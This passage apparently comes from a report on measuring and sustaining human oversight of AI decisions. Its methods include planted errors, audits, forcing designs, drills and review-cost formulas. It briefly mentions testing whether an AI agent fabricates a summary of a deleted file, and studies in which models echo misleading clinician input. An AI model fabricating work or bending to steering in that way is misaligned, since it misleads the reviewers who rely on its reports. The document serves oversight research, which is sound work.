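Researchers have also used SAGAT with groups. *Measuring situation awareness and team effectiveness in pediatric acute care* (Coolen, Draaisma and Loeffen, 2019) tested 24 hospital teams of two nurses and two doctors in simulated emergencies. The National Academies committee lists the study among those in which shared awareness predicted how well a team performed.

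The method could be adapted for a ministry or a hospital board, though nobody appears to have tried this. For example, if a hospital used AI to help decide which emergency patients to send home, the secretary could interrupt a board meeting without warning and ask members to close their papers and answer a dozen questions alone. In a version of SAGAT for nuclear control rooms, operators report whether a reading has risen, fallen or stayed the same. That format would suit a board because it needs to know trends more than exact figures.

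| Level | Possible question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Are doctors overruling the software more often than last quarter, less often or about as often? | Hospital records |
| Comprehension | Which patients account for most of the change? | An analyst who has read the cases |
| Projection | Will more of the patients sent home return within a week next quarter? | Records at the end of next quarter |

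The secretary would mark each member mainly on what their job requires, since the finance director does not need to know everything the medical director must know. Members could fairly object that they can look figures up, whereas a pilot often has no time to do so.

A more serious problem is that nobody at the hospital knows all the right answers. In a simulator, the experimenter knows them because the computer generates the situation. The hospital can only mark its board's answers against its own records. If the software is sending home patients who need treatment and nobody has recorded this, board members will get full marks for believing the records. Testing whether people would notice such a failure requires cases in which somebody already knows what is wrong.

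### Why the override rate misleads

Many offices can already calculate the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change. Suppose it falls from 10% to 4% over a year. If reviewers override only outputs that are wrong, the drop could mean that the AI made fewer errors, that reviewers caught a smaller share of them, or both.

| | AI outputs that are wrong | Errors reviewers catch | Override rate | Errors that get through, per 1,000 outputs |
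|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12.5% | 80% | 10% | 25 |
| After, if the AI improved | 5% | 80% | 4% | 10 |
| After, if reviewers checked less | 12.5% | 32% | 4% | 85 |

The manager sees 4% whether the public is much safer or in much more danger. Kasneci and Kasneci warn against confusing these two cases. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree with an AI agent less over time, as a possible sign that they are giving in to it. But disagreement would also fall if the agent improved, so a decline is only a reason to investigate. Agreement in a single case is also ambiguous because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, the person may have relied on the AI or reached the same answer alone.

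An institution can distinguish the two histories by planting errors. Someone outside the review team puts 100 known mistakes into the AI's outputs, records where they are, and removes any that reviewers miss before they affect a real person. Reviewers will find about 80 of them if they still catch 80% of errors, or about 32 if they now catch 32%. Dividing the 4% override rate by the share caught then gives an estimate of the AI's error rate, which is 5% in the first case (4%/0.8) and 12.5% in the second (4%/0.32).

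If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 71% and 87% (a 95% confidence interval). If they catch 16 of 20, the range is 58% to 92%. Twenty planted errors are therefore enough to reveal a fall from 80% to 32%, but not a modest decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, the office would need to plant about 290 errors before the change and 290 after it.

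The test also needs some outputs known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Wrong rejections also inflate the override rate. If 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers overturn 2% of the correct ones, those wrong rejections add 1.9 percentage points.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have planted errors on a large scale for years, using a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and immediately learns whether the threat was planted. If it was, she inspects the bag again with the planted image removed.

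Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. In the earlier years, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. By the last six months, the same reliability took 189 images, because screeners were catching so many planted threats that their scores had bunched together near the top. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the stored images, and the data cannot show which.

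The researchers also had the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on planted images were also more likely to catch these items, so the planted images measure something useful. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items, only 79%, than of the planted images. Part of the gap may come from how testers chose and hid the items, and the rate for actual smugglers is not necessarily 79%. Still, an institution should assume its score on planted errors is probably too high, and rely on it more for comparisons over time.

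Some planted images also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 planted images to 83 professional screeners. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to spot. The effect was small overall. The researchers estimated that without these flaws the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

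Planting threats affects screeners' performance as well as measuring it. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and real bombs almost never do, so planted ones help keep screeners alert. The score therefore describes their performance while the planting continues. Planting can also mislead screeners, because one who learns that a suspicious item was not planted may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

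### Choosing which errors to plant

Planted errors that look fake will probably be a bigger problem in offices than in airports. A gun looks much the same in any bag, but nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI summary can go wrong. Staff will plant the mistakes they can think of, such as a wrong date or an invented quotation, and may forget omissions, which are harder to catch.

Suppose an office plants 50 invented facts and 50 omissions. Reviewers catch 45 of the inventions and 15 of the omissions, or 60% overall. If nine in ten of the AI's real errors are omissions, reviewers will catch only about 36% of them (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 90%). The office should therefore publish a separate score for each kind of error, and use an audit to estimate how common each kind is.

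An office can also plant real mistakes that the AI made in earlier cases. These look authentic, but they are probably easier to catch than the mistakes nobody has found, because somebody has already caught them. The office could use another AI model to write harder ones, though that model might not produce the kinds of errors it would make itself.

### Estimating the errors nobody has found

Planted errors test the reviewers, but an office also needs to know how many real errors get past them. It can take a random sample of approved cases and have an expert decide each one again from the original evidence. If she checks 300 cases and finds no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of exactly 1% the chance of drawing 300 correct cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When no errors are found, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the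 number of cases checked, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases.

An office that decides 12,000 cases a year could pass this audit and still get nearly 120 of them wrong. That figure assumes the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she would miss half of them, finding no errors in 300 cases shows only that the error rate is below about 2%.

The precision of an estimated failure rate depends far more on the number of cases sampled than on their share of the total. Home Office specialists read 203 of the asylum summaries, well under 1% of the total, and failed 45 of them. If they chose those 203 at random, the failure rate across all the summaries, by their marking standard, was probably between 17% and 28%, which is precise enough to act on.

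Two reviewers who check the same cases separately can also estimate how many errors both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish by catching, marking and releasing some, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 20 of the second's 30, so she seems to catch about two-thirds of errors. If her 40 are two-thirds of the total, there are about 60:

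40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the reviewers found 50 different errors, which leaves about 10 unseen. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be as high as 70. It could be higher still if the reviewers share blind spots. If both were unable to see another 15 errors, their lists would not change and the formula would still give 60, but the true total would be about 75.

### How long a failure lasts before anyone notices

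Kasneci and Kasneci list average time to detection as a possible indicator. Detection time matters because an error that affects a few people a week can harm hundreds if it goes undetected for years.

Suppose an office decides 500 cases a week, and a software update makes its AI ignore foreign pensions, which affects one case in 100. Auditors check 20 random cases a week. On average, they will draw the first affected case after about five and a half weeks. One case looks like an isolated slip. If they need three before they suspect the software, the wait is about 15 weeks, and by then the update has affected about 75 people. Checking 100 cases a week would cut that wait to three weeks.

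Average time to detection is seriously flawed as a measure because it covers only failures that somebody eventually detects. An office that finds obvious faults in two days but never finds subtle ones will report an average of two days. The office may also get the starting dates wrong if it counts from the first complaint, so when staff find a fault, they should search old cases for its first appearance.

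A drill avoids both problems, because the organiser knows when the fault began. Kasneci and Kasneci propose introducing controlled faults into realistic work to see whether the whole organisation detects, contains and recovers from them. In the pensions example, an organiser could give a team closed files with AI recommendations that ignore foreign pensions. She would note when a reviewer first spots the pattern, when a manager hears about it, and when somebody stops the system. If the reviewer noticed on day 2 and the manager heard on day 20, better AI training for reviewers would not solve the problem. Closed files protect claimants, but staff who realise the files are old may guess it is a test.

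An office can also withdraw the AI for a week and measure how many cases staff decide and how accurately. This tests whether the office could stop using the AI if it had to.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest testing the AI itself by giving an agent a task it cannot complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it admits this or makes something up. These proposals are sensible, but neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Kasneci and Kasneci tested them, and Kasneci and Kasneci describe their own indicators as illustrative.

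### What review times can show

Analyzing computer logs is cheaper than running drills. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether reviewers spend less time on each decision while approving just as many, and whether they take longer over more complex work. They would also track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

An average review time hides most of this. A reviewer who spends eight minutes on every file has the same average as one who spends two minutes on simple files and 14 on hard ones, but the second is probably more attentive. Faster reviews can also be a sign of experience.

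Logs are better evidence that a reviewer didn't check something than that she did. A transcript of 15,000 words takes about an hour to read at 250 words a minute. If she approved the case four minutes after opening it, and had not seen the transcript before, she did not read it all. If the file was open for an hour, she may have read it or been doing something else.

### When the measure becomes a target

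Managers who have a score for each reviewer will be tempted to judge reviewers by it. According to Buser and colleagues, the European Union requires extra training for airport screeners whose scores on planted images fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. This gives screeners a reason to learn what planted images look like, which doesn't make passengers safer. In an office, reviewers could warn each other which files contain planted errors, and managers who want a good result could plant easy ones. An outside body has less reason to plant easy errors, and it can change the errors often.

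Mitchell and colleagues accept that measuring reviewers in these ways is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data for purposes other than better oversight. They leave open how to weigh these concerns against the benefits. They would themselves use the planted errors a reviewer misses to decide when that reviewer needs a break, a change of task or retraining, which requires results for each reviewer.

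But an institution does not need to score individuals just to learn whether it would notice a failure. One hundred planted errors spread across a team of 20 are enough to estimate the team's detection rate to within about eight percentage points. Scores with consequences for individuals need a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 planted images per screener at the airport. If reviewers vary as much as screeners do, scoring each member of a team of 20 would take more than 4,000 planted errors. Reporting only the team's score is therefore less intrusive and requires far fewer planted errors. However, a team can score well even if one member approves everything.

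### Who publishes the results

Few institutions publish measurements of whether they would notice a failure. The British government has published evaluations of its AI consultation and asylum tools, including how often reviewers changed or withdrew the output, but these figures don't measure what share of the errors reviewers caught. No ministry, court or hospital appears to publish how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

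Airport results are mostly secret too. The airport in the European study is anonymous. The GAO, the US Congress's auditor, left the results of covert tests out of its 2017 report on aviation security because the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, considered them classified or sensitive. There is a good reason for this, since smugglers could use the results to learn which items screeners miss. A hospital or a benefits office has a weaker case for secrecy, although figures on wrongly approved claims could help fraudsters.

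Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether anyone uses the results. In 2016 the GAO found that some American airports had not reported test data on their screeners between 2009 and 2014, as the TSA required, and that TSA officials did not systematically look for national trends in the data they had. The TSA agreed to the GAO's recommendation that it collect complete results from planted images and analyse them nationally. But three years later, GAO's *Aviation Security* reported that one of the TSA's two covert testing programmes still could not ensure the quality of its results. Airports had a clear task, a legal duty and a known enemy, so an office that plants errors in AI summaries should expect to have at least as much trouble keeping good records.

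### What incident databases can show

Outsiders who cannot see an institution's own figures often turn to public lists of failures. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects reports of harm involving AI, many from the news. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,339 of its entries from 2015 to 2025, and one of the researchers checked the models' labels. They counted an incident as overreliance only when all three models agreed. Overreliance incidents grew in number over the decade and remained a substantial share of the total.

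This is good evidence that people rely on AI without checking it and that harm sometimes follows. It cannot show how often this happens, because the database does not record how many times people used AI without incident. If reports about hospitals rise from 20 to 60 a year, the software may have become more dangerous, three times as many hospitals may be using it, or journalists may have become more interested. The share of incidents that involve overreliance also depends on which failures get reported.

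A failure that nobody notices never enters the database. An institution that checks carefully and admits its mistakes may therefore have more entries than one that misses all of its own, so ranking institutions by number of incidents could make the better one look worse. Mandatory reporting would reduce the dependence on journalists, but it would still cover only failures that somebody has noticed.

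The databases are more useful as a source of examples. A hospital that reads how an AI error fooled doctors elsewhere can plant the same error in its own files and see whether its staff catch it.

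## Interfaces and work practices that keep people able to catch errors

If a hospital plants errors in its files and its doctors miss most of them, it can change what the doctors see on the screen or how it organises their work. Researchers have tested several screen designs in trials, though mostly in short sessions. The evidence for work practices such as rotation and fallback drills comes mainly from experience in aviation, medicine and other dangerous work.

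### Thinking first and looking second

The software can make the benefits officer record her own view before she sees the AI's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't anchor her judgment. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think for themselves before or while they see the AI's answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times in four. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

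| Share who picked the right ingredient | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forcing more than tripled the success rate on questions the AI got wrong, but people without AI still did much better on them. The overall scores were almost identical, which implies that forcing also made people do slightly worse when the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same trade-off. Forcing is therefore most useful where following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

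Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that people least liked the designs that helped them most, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but were only slightly less willing to use them often (3.62 against 3.78 on a five-point scale), a gap that could be due to chance. However, people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An office that chooses software by asking staff which version they prefer could easily pick the one that lets more errors through.

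The three forcing designs did about equally well, so an office might start with the one that takes the least time. A 30-second wait on each file would add an hour to the day of an officer who handles 120 files. Clicking a button takes almost no time, but someone with a daily target will probably click it every time.

Forcing designs don't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs did worst with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

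With language models, whether people record their own view before or after seeing the AI's may matter less than early work suggested. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who gave their own view first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's view first scored 85%, not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did better by 8.9 percentage points. Among doctors who followed the instructions, the AI-first group was also about a minute and a half faster per case. The AI alone scored higher than either group, so following it usually helped. The trial is therefore better evidence of how recording a view first can lower scores and slow doctors down than of how well it protects people from a bad recommendation.

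It also exposed a flaw in the procedure. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI's supposedly independent analysis then tended to repeat them. In a sample of these cases, the AI listed all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had gone first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect on 21 configurations of eight models. After reading a misleading opinion from a simulated clinician, the models included the correct diagnosis in their lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was nearly 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. An easy remedy is for the software to record the reviewer's view but hide it from the AI until the AI has answered.

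### When explanations help

Readers can take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and not examine it, though designers often hope explanations will let people spot faulty reasoning without slowing them down. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

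An explanation is more likely to help when it makes the answer easy to check. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem unaided. If the benefits system explains a refusal with "unexplained deposit of £900", the officer still has to find out where the money came from. She can see the mistake in seconds if the system shows her the sister's letter beside the bank statement.

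Some explanations can also help people catch AI errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Those who saw GPT-4's reasoning step by step were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A bare diagnosis, or a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, did not significantly improve accuracy. Showing alternatives doesn't guarantee that people will consider them. Radiologists who saw the list followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who saw the reasoning.

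Part of the gain may have come from better answers, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference. But this also excluded the cases where the format could have made the most difference.

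Showing people the underlying data may work better than showing them the machine's reasons. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) describes tests with 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. They used software that recommended how to keep aircraft apart, and it worked perfectly until it directed one aircraft towards another. The half who also had a display of the aircraft's altitudes coped much better with this first failure and correctly answered more questions testing their awareness of the traffic. The display also slightly improved their routine work, so transparency had no obvious trade-off here. However, it gave them information that the other participants lacked. A caseworker who already has 50 pages of evidence may not benefit from having more of it on the screen.

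### Links, gaps and confidence ratings

For a written summary, the equivalent of the altitude display is a link from each claim to the exact passage behind it. These links help readers catch invented or distorted claims, but only if readers use them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on source links.

Even people who read the sources can be misled. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI's answers with citations and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The citations were informative, since the AI was right 93% of the time when most raters thought at least one citation supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise.

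When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians who saw no support for the AI in the citations kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a citation supported the AI kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. All the physicians had recorded their own answer first, but that did not stop some from abandoning a correct one.

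Links to sources don't show readers which parts of a summary are most doubtful, a criticism *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) makes of ChatGPT and NotebookLM. Highlighting can direct attention, but *HoT* (2025) cites earlier research in which good highlights saved time and poor ones made people less accurate.

Readers need a different display to find omissions. *PaperTrail* (2026) presents an interface for questions about scientific papers that marks unsupported claims in the AI's answer and lists claims from the papers that the answer left out. In an asylum summary, such a list might include the sentence about the soldiers and the brother. The list would have to be short, because everything the AI omitted would be nearly as long as the transcript. Software would then have to choose which omissions to show, and it could miss the same sentence again.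 Kasneci and Kasneci also propose showing where sources conflict instead of silently reconciling them, and separating evidence from the AI's inferences. Both ideas are sensible but would give reviewers more to read.

Confidence ratings take less time. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Some physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a confidence score and traffic light based on the average rating from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

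This is one of the more promising results, because glancing at a traffic light takes almost no time or effort. But half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than in a system anyone would use, and the trial does not show how much of the effect came from the light and how much from the reminder. If the three rating models make the same mistake as the adviser, the light may turn green and make the mistake more persuasive.

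Training people in AI does not seem to be enough to ensure that they catch its errors. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians scored 14 percentage points lower with flawed advice than with error-free advice. The trial did not compare them with untrained physicians, so training may still have helped.

### Asking for approval less often

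To reduce approval fatigue among people who supervise AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a unit of work and then show all the changes together. Suppose an agent updates 200 claimants' addresses in a copy of the database. A clerk who approved them one at a time might not notice that 40 people had moved to the same street, but she could see it in a list. Batch review suits only work that staff can undo or hold back, because the agent has already acted by the time anyone looks.

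A study of medical alerts indirectly supports asking less often. In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported that American primary-care clinicians became less likely to accept computer alerts as they received more of them, especially repeated ones.

Before a serious step, such as deleting records or stopping someone's benefits, the software can require an explicit check. The officer might have to open the evidence, confirm the claimant's identity and write her reason in her own words. Surgical checklists are a useful precedent. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist. But David Urbach and colleagues found no significant drop in deaths at 101 hospitals in Ontario after the province made checklists compulsory. The teams there may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations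 the list was meant to start, or their patients may have had less to gain.

Carmakers have also tried to keep drivers attentive by prompting them. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla updated two million cars in December 2023 with more prominent alerts and extra checks that drivers were paying attention. Drivers could ignore some of the new features, and within four months the American road-safety regulator had opened an investigation that covered the update.

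A prompt can instead ask people to think about what they are approving. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested such prompts with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some got no questions. The researchers concluded that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most.

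The results support a weaker claim. People who answered those questions accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the "what if" questions, but not significantly fewer than people who got no questions. They also judged the AI's work less accurately than people who got no questions, after adjustment for differences between people and tasks. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful. An office should test a pop-up question on its own staff before using it on thousands of cases.

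### Unaided work, rotation and breaks

Better interfaces won't help a reviewer who can no longer recognize a good decision. Mitchell and colleagues listed possible remedies, along with interface changes, but did not test them. Some already had direct evidence, such as recording one's own view first and planting errors. They mark a few as new proposals, including a check on whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. Regular unaided work, rotation, breaks, separate roles and better incentives have a longer history, though mostly outside AI.

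Aviation is the best-known precedent for having people work without automation. In 2013 the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow, because it worried that constant use of automatic systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. The advice was not binding, and three years later a government inspector reported that the FAA did not know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

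The evidence for the advice is reasonable but indirect. In a 2016 simulator study of 126 airline pilots by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, those with more practice flew more precisely by hand. The pilots also flew different aircraft and routes, so practice may not explain all of the gap. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but many struggled to keep track of their position without the map display or to recognise a failed instrument. No trial has shown that more hand-flying prevents accidents, and accidents are too rare for such a trial to be practical.

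Casner's result suggests that an office should have staff practise judging cases rather than filling in the old forms. The benefits officer could decide three files a day from the original evidence, without seeing the AI's recommendation. At 15 minutes each, they would take 45 minutes, or about 9% of her day. The office could also use her answers to audit the AI. Nobody knows whether three files a day is enough.

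Rotation moves people between tasks, or between work with and without AI. This should keep skills in use and relieve boredom, but it does not guarantee that people stay skilled. The Polish colonoscopy doctors used AI only on some days, and their unaided detection rate still fell, though perhaps for other reasons. Rotation also reduces expertise when people leave a speciality just as they are getting good at it.

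People are poor at watching for rare signals, and enforced breaks might reduce their fatigue, but what works in the laboratory may not help professionals. In English breast screening, two specialists normally read each batch of X-rays in the same order. In 2016 Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported a trial of nearly 1.2 million women that tested having the second reader use a different order, so that both readers would not be tired for the same women. This did not increase the number of cancers found. The trial did not test breaks, and an officer approving AI recommendations may tire differently. Breaks are worth having for the staff's sake, but managers should measure whether they improve detection.

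The English programme also illustrates independent second reading. A second reader can find what the first overlooked, as long as she doesn't see the first reader's answer. Reading everything twice doubles the work, so most offices could do it only for a random sample and the most serious cases.

### Who reviews, and what they gain by approving

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee an AI system if they benefit when its output is approved. For example, an officer whose bonus depends on closing files benefits every time she approves one.

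The best evidence for this comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues had some auditors assigned to factories at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment suggests that honest checking depends on who pays the checker, but it changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much separating auditors from factories would have achieved without the rechecks.

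In a benefits office, reviewers could report to someone who has no target for clearing the backlog. This would sacrifice some local knowledge, since the people who understand the work best often run it. Managers should also reward reviewers for rejecting a recommendation when a second reviewer finds the rejection justified, because rewarding every rejection would encourage them to reject good recommendations.

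Research on high-reliability organisations offers a model of such a culture. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which did dangerous work with few accidents. In an often-told story from this research, a sailor on a carrier reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck. Officers diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor in a formal ceremony.

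These studies describe the organisations' habits well but are weak evidence that the habits caused their safety records. The researchers chose organisations for those records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed, so less reliable organisations may have had the same habits. An aircraft carrier's officers can also see the danger of a loose tool, whereas a benefits manager who stops the system over one odd letter may see no result except a longer queue. She would need her superiors to agree in advance that a justified stop counts as good work even if it proves to be a false alarm.

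### Practising for the day the AI stops

A written plan for working without a faulty AI system is a start, but staff may not follow it. In 2018 Ethan Larsen and colleagues examined 76 American patient-safety reports linked to failures of electronic health records. In 46% of them, the hospital either had no procedure for the failure or had one that its staff did not follow.

In a fallback drill, managers switch off the AI for a day without much warning. Staff work from the originals, decide which cases can wait and find out which forms or passwords nobody has any more. A drill each quarter would take up about 1.5% of working time, and the office would lose only part of that day's output. A drill might have revealed the accounting firm's lost skills in time. Like the other work practices, it needs a trial to measure how much it improves recovery from a real AI failure.

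### A design for 50,000 submissions

Suppose an agency reviewing safety at water plants receives 50,000 submissions. Reading each one properly and noting its points takes three minutes, or 2,500 hours for them all. The agency wants to use AI to summarise them but still notice the few about a switched-off alarm.

Staff first read 1,500 randomly chosen submissions in full and list the points in each before they see the AI's themes. A colleague reads 300 of the same submissions without seeing their notes. Any point that at least 100 people made has a 95% chance of appearing in this sample. If the AI's list lacks a point that staff found, they correct the list and run the tool again, which is cheap.

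The sample has only a 14% chance of including at least one of five letters about the alarm, so the agency also needs a targeted search. Two AI tools from different companies search every submission, and plant engineers add their own search terms. The tools look for reports of a specific danger, first-hand accounts of rule-breaking, and facts that contradict the draft summary. Staff read the 2,000 most promising submissions in full.

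Someone outside the team tests the search by adding 100 invented submissions, each containing a rare but serious warning, and removes them before anyone counts opinions. The same person inserts 20 false claims into a draft summary that contains 180 real ones. Staff then compare all 200 claims with the linked passages.

| Task | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| Read 1,500 random submissions | 75 |
| Read 300 of them a second time | 15 |
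| Read 2,000 submissions from the search | 100 |
| Write, track and remove the planted items | 30 |
| Check 200 claims at six minutes each | 20 |
| Settle disagreements and correct the summary | 20 |
| Total | 260 |

This is about a tenth of the time needed to read everything and would cost £7,800 at £30 an hour. It is 12 times the 22 hours that experts spent checking the AI's work in the water review.

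The agency would still miss some warnings. Suppose the search picks up 80 of the 100 planted warnings, and staff recognise 72 of those as serious. If the real submissions contain 50 other warnings, each made by one person and as easy to find as the planted ones, the agency would find about 36 and miss 14. It would probably miss more, because real workers may describe a danger less clearly than someone inventing one. A random check of 3,500 submissions without the search would include only three or four of the 50.

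The agency is more likely to catch at least one of the five letters about the alarm. If it had an independent 72% chance of catching each letter, it would almost certainly catch at least one. If the letters are so alike that it catches all or none, the chance is 72%.

A few false claims would also remain in the summary. If staff catch 17 of the 20 planted false claims and 18 that weren't planted, there were probably about 21 unplanted ones, which leaves about three. And if the AI puts 10% of submissions under the wrong theme, about 4,700 unread submissions will stay there. That would hardly change the ranking of common opinions, but someone who looked up her own submission might find it under the wrong theme.

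An agency with less time can shrink the search if it wants to know what most people think, but if it is looking for dangers, it should keep the full search and read a smaller random sample.

### Where to spend the time

These checks can use up much of the time the AI saved. In the Home Office pilot, summaries saved 23 minutes a case on transcript review, and a 15-minute check of every summary would reduce that to eight. If an institution adds extra steps everywhere, its staff will also learn to click through them, including in the cases that matter.

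A check is worth its cost when

p × c × H > k

where p is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, c is the share of those errors that the check catches, H is the harm from an error that nobody could later undo, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose a 15-minute check costs £7.50 and catches 60% of errors. The other figures in this table are also invented.

| Decision | AI error rate | Lasting harm per error | Harm prevented per check |
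|---|---|---|---|
| Small overpayment, easy to recover | 1% | £50 | £0.30 |
| Refusal, with an appeal months later | 1% | £2,000 | £12 |
| Refusal that could lead to eviction | 0.2% | £20,000 | £24 |
| Routine renewal | 0.1% | £500 | £0.30 |

The office should check both kinds of refusal and let the other two through unchecked. Refusals that could lead to eviction deserve the most attention because the harm is large and hard to reverse, even though the AI makes fewer mistakes on them. A right of appeal lowers H only if people use it and win in time. The calculation leaves out correct decisions that a reviewer wrongly overturns, which weaken the case for checking. It also assigns a value to suffering that people will reasonably dispute.

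Kasneci and Kasneci propose a similar division for AI agents. Software would carry out low-risk actions alone, a person would confirm medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. The formula is one way to set the boundaries between these levels and adjust them as the AI changes. If the error rate for ordinary refusals fell from 1% to 0.1%, each check would prevent only £1.20 of harm, and the office could use the time elsewhere.

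The office has to know p to use the formula, so it should keep reading a small random sample of even its safest decisions. If the error rate for renewals rose from 0.1% to 5%, each check would prevent £15 of harm, but an office that had stopped sampling renewals would still be letting them all through unchecked.

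## Laws, auditors and outside observers

When an office cannot discover its own mistakes, someone outside has to look for them, or a law has to require the office to record, report or explain what it otherwise would not.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, asylum and public benefits. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

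Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they know of no earlier EU law that names one. They doubt that the supplier is the right party to bear the duty. A supplier controls the screen and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on conditions in the office that uses the system. The Act requires that office to appoint competent reviewers, but this requirement doesn't mention automation bias. A supplier might try to comply by putting a warning on the login page, which would inform an officer with four minutes for each file about her bias but give her no more time to review it.

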